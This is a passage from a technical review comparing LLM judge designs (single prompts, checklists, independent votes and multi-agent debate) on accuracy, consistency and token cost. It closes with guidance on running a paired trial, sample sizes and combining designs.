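The nine models are no longer the newest, and three of the four tests use fixed labels instead of grades for open-ended writing. A developer can calculate the same correlation from a labelled sample of their own texts. Kohli found that the estimate stabilized after about 200 items.

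### Debate compared with independent votes

A debate may beat a single judge only because it uses more model calls, so a fair test would compare it with independent votes using the same number of calls. A version later added to ChatEval comes close to this test. In it, agents with different roles judge separately and the system averages their results. The table combines ChatEval's results on the 80 FairEval questions with those of the 2023 method in which one judge writes six evaluations, three in each order.

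| Method | ChatGPT accuracy | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 53.7% | 60.8% | $2.90 |
| Separate votes with different roles | 55.5% | 61.5% | $8.70 |
| Six evaluations by one judge | 58.7% | 62.5% | $6.38 |
| Debate | 60.0% | 63.8% | $12.30 |

The debate had the highest accuracy with both models, but it cost the most. Its lead over six evaluations by one judge was only one question with each model, and with GPT-4 it cost almost twice as much. This comparison does not show whether a few more independent evaluations would have closed the gap.

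On Topical-Chat, GPT-4's average correlation was 0.658 with one agent, 0.664 with separate votes and 0.684 with debate. On groundedness, however, separate votes did better than debate, at 0.781 compared with 0.722. The separate agents also had different roles but did not lose accuracy on groundedness, so the debate itself, rather than the roles, may have caused the drop.

Harrasse and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hangfan Zhang and colleagues, which found that debates among copies of one model rarely beat simple baselines despite using more computation. Zhang and colleagues recommend using different models. Kohli's results suggest that developers should first check whether those models make different errors.

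## Choosing between the designs: a fair trial and its cost

Few researchers have tested a single prompt, a judgement split into parts and a debate on the same texts with the same models. *ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest comparison. It tested 15 judging methods with each of 25 open models on 1,030 pairs of responses that people had compared. The pairs came from MT-Bench, two parts of LLMBar, and InstruSum, a set of summaries written to specific requests. Every judge saw each pair in both orders.

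The base prompt was a direct request for the better response. Other methods had the judge compare the responses on several aspects, or write its own metrics for the task before deciding. The debate followed ChatEval, with several roles speaking in turn. The table also includes a majority vote over nine answers from the same model. Self-agreement is Krippendorff's α between a judge's verdicts in the two orders of the responses.

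| Method | Average accuracy, 25 models | Accuracy with the best model for each dataset | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | 66.2% | 84.8% | 0.46 |
| Judge writes metrics first | 67.1% | 85.4% | 0.46 |
| Aspects in separate calls | 63.6% | 82.0% | 0.51 |
| Aspects in one call | 60.8% | 78.0% | 0.44 |
| Nine votes, with reasoning | 66.2% | 86.1% | 0.45 |
| Debate, one round | 62.4% | 82.7% | 0.31 |
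| Debate, two rounds | 62.3% | 84.1% | 0.30 |

Debate lowered average accuracy by almost 4 points and made judges much less consistent when the answers swapped places. The loss was smaller with the best models, where two rounds of debate came within 0.7 points of the base prompt.

The effect of judging by aspect depended on the data. With separate calls, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.1% on LLMBar's ordinary pairs but fell from 53.5% to 42.3% on its misleading ones. A misleading response can probably win on aspects such as clarity and detail while failing to do what the user asked.

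This is strong evidence against assuming that a more elaborate method is more accurate, but it doesn't settle which of the three designs to choose. None of the methods was a yes-or-no checklist with a fixed scoring rule, and newer models have replaced all 25 judges.

### Newer comparisons

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested rubrics, panels and debate on 650 questions with six answers each. They measured how often a judge's verdict on a pair changed when the two answers swapped places. This inconsistency fell by 16.1% when the judge wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair. A panel of three strong models was inconsistent on 6.7% of easy pairs, compared with 7.2% for its best member.

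ChatEval's debate raised the rate from 12.9% to 33.4% on easy pairs with Qwen3 4B. With the larger Qwen3 30B, it raised the rate on easy pairs but lowered it on hard ones, from 64.9% to 51.8%. The improvement on hard pairs is doubtful, because the same model had a rate of only 41.3% in the study's main test. The study also used different judges for rubrics, panels and debate, so its results cannot be used to rank the three methods.

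In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared a single judge with debate on 600 Korean essays and 700 SummEval summaries, using the same rubric and six models. In the main debate, a strict agent and a lenient agent read each other's scores and reasons over four rounds, and the final score was their average. The table gives the root mean square error (RMSE), the typical distance from the human score with extra weight on large errors, and Spearman's ρ.

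| Method | Essays: RMSE | Essays: ρ | SummEval: RMSE | SummEval: ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 0.499 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| Debate, two neutral agents | 0.733 | 0.451 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Debate, strict and lenient agents | 0.935 | 0.424 | 0.813 | 0.409 |

The single judge did best on every measure. Most of the extra error came from the strict role, since two neutral agents nearly matched the single judge on SummEval. When a strict agent was paired with a lenient one, the final scores were closer to the strict agent's than to the midpoint between the two. All the judges were fairly small models, and other roles might work better.

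In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judge models, the best majority vote reached 89.61% accuracy, only 0.06 points above the best single judge. The best debate reached 87.04%, slightly below the 87.81% that the participating model reached alone. Debate did better in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), where it beat single prompts with the same small models at labelling responses for safety.

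### Why scores from separate papers cannot settle it

CheckEval and ChatEval both report results on Topical-Chat, but from separate experiments, so their scores are not directly comparable. ChatEval, which uses debate, reports a Spearman correlation of 0.684 using GPT-4, while CheckEval reports 0.63 using GPT-4 Turbo. Lee and colleagues left multi-agent methods out of CheckEval's main baselines to keep the comparison simple. They also compare CheckEval with several other strong methods, but warn that those comparisons are not like for like. The next table adds other results for CheckEval and ChatEval.

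| Method | Model | Who ran it | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | GPT-4 | Its developers | 0.588 |
| G-Eval | GPT-4 | Kim and colleagues | 0.623 |
| G-Eval | GPT-4 Turbo | Lee and colleagues | 0.59 |
| CheckEval | GPT-4 Turbo | Lee and colleagues | 0.63 |
| ChatEval, single agent | GPT-4 | Chan and colleagues | 0.658 |
| ChatEval, debate | GPT-4 | Chan and colleagues | 0.684 |
| ChatEval, debate | GPT-4 | Kim and colleagues | 0.653 |

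A single agent achieved most of the lead over G-Eval that Chan and colleagues reported for ChatEval, so the prompt mattered more than the debate. When other researchers ran ChatEval, its result fell by 0.031, more than the 0.026 that debate had added.

ChatEval's single agent also scored higher than CheckEval, but this doesn't show that a single prompt beats a checklist. The two judges used different models and prompts, and the single agent corrected for position bias.

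Secondary sources can hide these differences. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey of multi-agent judges, reports that ChatEval improved correlation by about 10% to 16% over "single-agent prompting". Those percentages match ChatEval's lead over G-Eval, not its 4% lead over a single agent.

### Cost per item

API providers charge separately for input and output tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose the instructions and the text to be graded take up 1,000 tokens, and a checklist has 25 questions of 20 tokens each. One call with the whole list uses 1,000 + 25 × 20 = 1,500 input tokens. Separate calls for each question repeat the instructions and text 25 times, using 25 × 1,020 = 25,500 input tokens.

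In a debate with four messages of 200 tokens each, the input to each call also includes the earlier messages. The total input is 4 × 1,000 + 200 + 400 + 600 = 5,200 tokens.

The next table adds output, assuming 200 tokens for a single judge's reasons and score, 5 for each checklist answer and 200 for each debate message. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) lists GPT-5.4 at $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and GPT-5.4 mini at $0.75 and $4.50. These prices are from spring 2026, so a developer should substitute current ones for the chosen model.

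| Design | Input tokens | Output tokens | 1,000 items, GPT-5.4 mini | 1,000 items, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 1,000 | 200 | $1.65 | $5.50 |
| Checklist, one call | 1,500 | 125 | $1.69 | $5.63 |
| Checklist, 25 calls | 25,500 | 125 | $19.69 | $65.63 |
| Four independent votes | 4,000 | 800 | $6.60 | $22.00 |
| Debate, four messages | 5,200 | 800 | $7.50 | $25.00 |

A checklist in one call costs about the same as a single prompt with a short explanation. Debate costs about 4.5 times as much as the single prompt, but only 14% more than four independent votes. For pairwise judging, running both orders doubles all of these costs, and the second text makes each prompt longer.

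Prompt caching can make separate calls much cheaper. The provider stores the start of a prompt and charges less when later calls reuse it. If reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the 25 calls cost as much as 1,000 + 24 × 100 + 25 × 20 = 3,900 ordinary input tokens, and the GPT-5.4 total falls from $65.63 to $11.63. The question must come after the text in the prompt for this to work. Some providers also charge extra to store a prompt, or cache only prompts above a minimum length.

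Reasoning can have the opposite effect, because providers usually charge for it as output. If GPT-5.4 wrote 300 reasoning tokens in each of the 25 calls, the reasoning would add $112.50 per 1,000 items. A single call per item with 300 reasoning tokens would add $4.50.

Measured costs therefore differ from simple token counts. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, separate calls cost about 1.8 times as much as whole-list calls. Caching helped keep that ratio down. Without it, the ratio for one judge was 2.36, and it could be higher for longer lists. Harrasse and colleagues measured an average of 850 tokens per verdict for a single judge, 2,800 for ChatEval, 3,050 for D3's one-round version and 4,650 for its multi-round version.

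The choice of model can affect cost more than the choice of design. Lee and colleagues paid about $66 to grade the 1,600 SummEval summaries with GPT-4 Turbo, but $1.30 with GPT-4o-mini.

Rao and Callison-Burch also tested decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. One of them, Jev, answered about 5,000 criteria for $0.063. The three LLM judges cost 29 to 325 times as much. Jev was significantly less accurate than an LLM judge in only 4 of 27 comparisons. Its main disadvantage is that it gives no explanations, which makes badly worded criteria harder to find.

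### Setting up the trial

A developer can compare the designs on their own data in six steps:

1. **Collect human labels.** Choose texts like those the judge will grade, including enough poor ones to test whether it can detect them. At least two people should label each text independently, so that the developer can also measure how well people agree.
2. **Hold out a test set.** Use one part of the data to write prompts, remove questions and choose weights, and keep the rest for the final comparison. All summaries of one article should go in the same part, or the developer will test the judge on articles already used to improve its prompt.
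3. **Write a strong holistic rubric.** Give it the same requirements as the checklist, and spend as much time improving it as on the other designs.
4. **Match the budgets.** Compare a debate of four messages with four independent votes as well as with one call. Record the actual cost, including reasoning tokens.
5. **Change one thing at a time.** Test the holistic rubric and the checklist with one judge, then test each with several votes and with a debate.
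6. **Use paired tests.** Every design should grade the same texts, and the analysis should compare the results text by text.

Lail and Markham show why the budget matters. Their judges scored four responses to each of 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2 and had to give the best response the highest score. With one call per response, GPT-5.4 was right on 71.7% of questions. Adding one sentence about what mattered for that type of question raised this to 74.7% at almost no cost. Averaging eight scores per response raised it to 81.5% at five times the cost.

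GPT-5.4 mini also reached 81.5% with the added sentence and eight scores, at about a quarter of what eight scores from the larger model cost. A debate between copies of a large model therefore needs to beat both a single call to that model and a small model sampled several times. But Lail and Markham counted every tie for first place as an error, and averaging reduced ties from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%. Part of the gain may therefore come from finer scores, which a judge could also get from probability weighting.

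Changing one thing at a time is also useful within a design. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) starts with a common set-up for open-ended tasks, in which the judge takes one criterion per call and writes a critique before giving a true-or-false verdict. It then changes the critique, the type of verdict or the number of criteria per call. A similar approach in the study of strict and lenient agents showed that the strict role caused most of the damage, which could not have been found by testing only the complete debate.

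### Paired tests and sample size

The exact McNemar test, which Asgari and colleagues used to compare checklists, is suitable for verdicts that are either right or wrong. It is the same calculation as the sign test. Suppose a checklist and a holistic rubric are used to grade the same 625 texts, and exactly one of them is right on 125 of those texts. If the checklist is right on 78 of the 125 and the rubric on 47, the checklist's accuracy is about 5 percentage points higher, and the test gives a p-value of about 0.007.

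The number of texts needed depends on the accuracy gain d and the share p of texts on which exactly one design is right. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the 5% significance level:

n = (1.96√p + 0.84√(p − d²))² / d²

With p = 0.20 and d = 0.05, this gives about 625 texts. The table shows approximate numbers for other cases.

| Accuracy gain | One design right on 10% of texts | On 20% | On 30% |
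|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 870 | 1,740 | 2,610 |
| 5 points | 310 | 625 | 940 |
| 10 points | 75 | 155 | 235 |

The FairEval set has 80 questions. If one design is right and the other wrong on 20% of them, the gain would have to be about 14 points to be detected reliably. ChatEval reported gains from debate of 6.2 and 2.5 points on that set.

These numbers apply only if the texts are independent. If several summaries come from the same article, the developer should treat the article as the unit of analysis and may need more summaries. Zhang similarly compared designs on 200 questions instead of the 400 answers to them.

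For graded scores, the developer can use a paired bootstrap to compare the designs' correlations with human ratings. The developer repeatedly draws a random sample of texts with replacement, calculates both correlations on it and records the difference. The spread of these differences shows how uncertain the measured difference between the designs is.

With six versions of a judge, there are 15 possible pairs to compare, and testing all of them makes a false positive likely. The developer should instead choose two or three comparisons in advance, such as checklist against holistic rubric and debate against independent votes. A result that isn't significant doesn't prove that a cheaper design is just as good. To show that, the developer must decide beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable and check that the confidence interval excludes any larger loss.

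Human labels will usually cost far more than the judges. In Feng and colleagues' study, graduate-level researchers took an average of 7.3 minutes to compare two answers of clearly different quality and 10.4 minutes for similar ones. At that pace, one person would need 76 to 108 hours to label 625 pairs. Judging the same pairs by debate in both orders would cost about $31 at the GPT-5.4 prices above. If that many labels are unaffordable, a smaller trial can still rule out a very poor design, but it cannot justify paying more for a small gain.

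### Combining the designs

The simplest mixed design has several models answer the same checklist. The developer can take the majority answer to each question before calculating the score. Suppose a text meets all five criteria, but each of three judges wrongly answers "no" to a different one. Each judge gives a score of 0.8, so the average is 0.8. Taking the majority on each question corrects all three errors and gives 1.0. A majority vote doesn't help when the judges make the same mistake.

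*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) examines automated scoring of student answers in economics and medicine, and its results support testing such panels criterion by criterion. Replacing one human rater with a model did not lower the group's agreement on 91 of 103 criteria. The best set-up differed by subject. Prompts with course material worked well for economics, and scoring criteria one after another worked well for medicine. The study recommends checking every task and criterion against human ratings before use.

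Another approach gives each agent a different part of the rubric. *MADRAG* (2026) describes an essay-scoring system called MAGIC, in which specialised agents grade qualities such as grammar and organisation, and a coordinating model combines their results. It reports that MAGIC improved substantially on single agents. But if only one agent grades grammar, no other agent can outvote its mistakes, so this design is closer to a checklist with separate calls than to a panel.

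A developer can also use a cheap judge first and send only its uncertain answers to a more expensive one, which mainly saves money. Rao and Callison-Burch tried this with decision models followed by LLM judges. Even with the best possible thresholds, accuracy was never more than 2.7 points above the best single judge, because the models tended to make the same errors.

### Choosing by purpose

**Ranking systems.** A holistic prompt is often enough when the systems differ clearly, because errors on individual texts average out. A checklist can help when the systems are close. Prosa (Malaquias Junior et al.) ranked 16 models with three judges. With holistic scores, the two judges that disagreed most gave only 7 models the same rank, even though the average correlation between rankings was 0.986. With checklists, they gave 14 models the same rank, and all 16 after filtering.

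The result before filtering is the better evidence, because the filters used the same judges and models as the final ranking. Neither result shows that people would rank the models the same way. A panel may be worthwhile when a single judge could favour its own developer's models.

For diagnosing faults, a checklist is the natural choice because each "no" points to a possible flaw. Dividing long outputs also helps. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of judges for AI research agents, found that judges detected errors more accurately when they examined individual steps or sections instead of the whole output. Adding rubric dimensions had a less consistent effect. A developer could therefore start with a few questions about each section before writing a longer list. Debate transcripts may suggest flaws that the list misses, but someone should check that these flaws are real before adding questions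 about them.

**Grading against known requirements.** A checklist suits this task if people agree on the requirements and on how strictly to apply them. If there is a reference answer and omissions matter, the questions should come from the reference. Splitting the text into more parts does not always improve accuracy. On ASQA, Zhang found that splitting both the answer and the reference used 71% to 74% more tokens than a holistic rubric but was less accurate than splitting only the reference. On QAMPARI, splitting the reference used 63% to 69% more tokens than the holistic rubric and gave almost no gain.

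**Judging open-ended quality.** When a text can be good in many ways, a strong holistic rubric is the best starting point. If scores vary between runs, the next step is to average several runs, and then to try a panel of models that make different errors. The best judge may depend on the quality being graded. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the best single judge of whether summaries stayed true to their source but one of the weakest at judging completeness.

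On one task in that study, a plain average of all the judges' scores had an agreement of 0.58 with human ratings, below the best single judge's 0.63. Weighting the judges with weights learned from labelled data raised the panel's agreement to 0.65. A system that chose the judges for each text did better still, but it also needed labelled data. Debate is worth its extra cost only if it beats independent votes on the developer's own test set.
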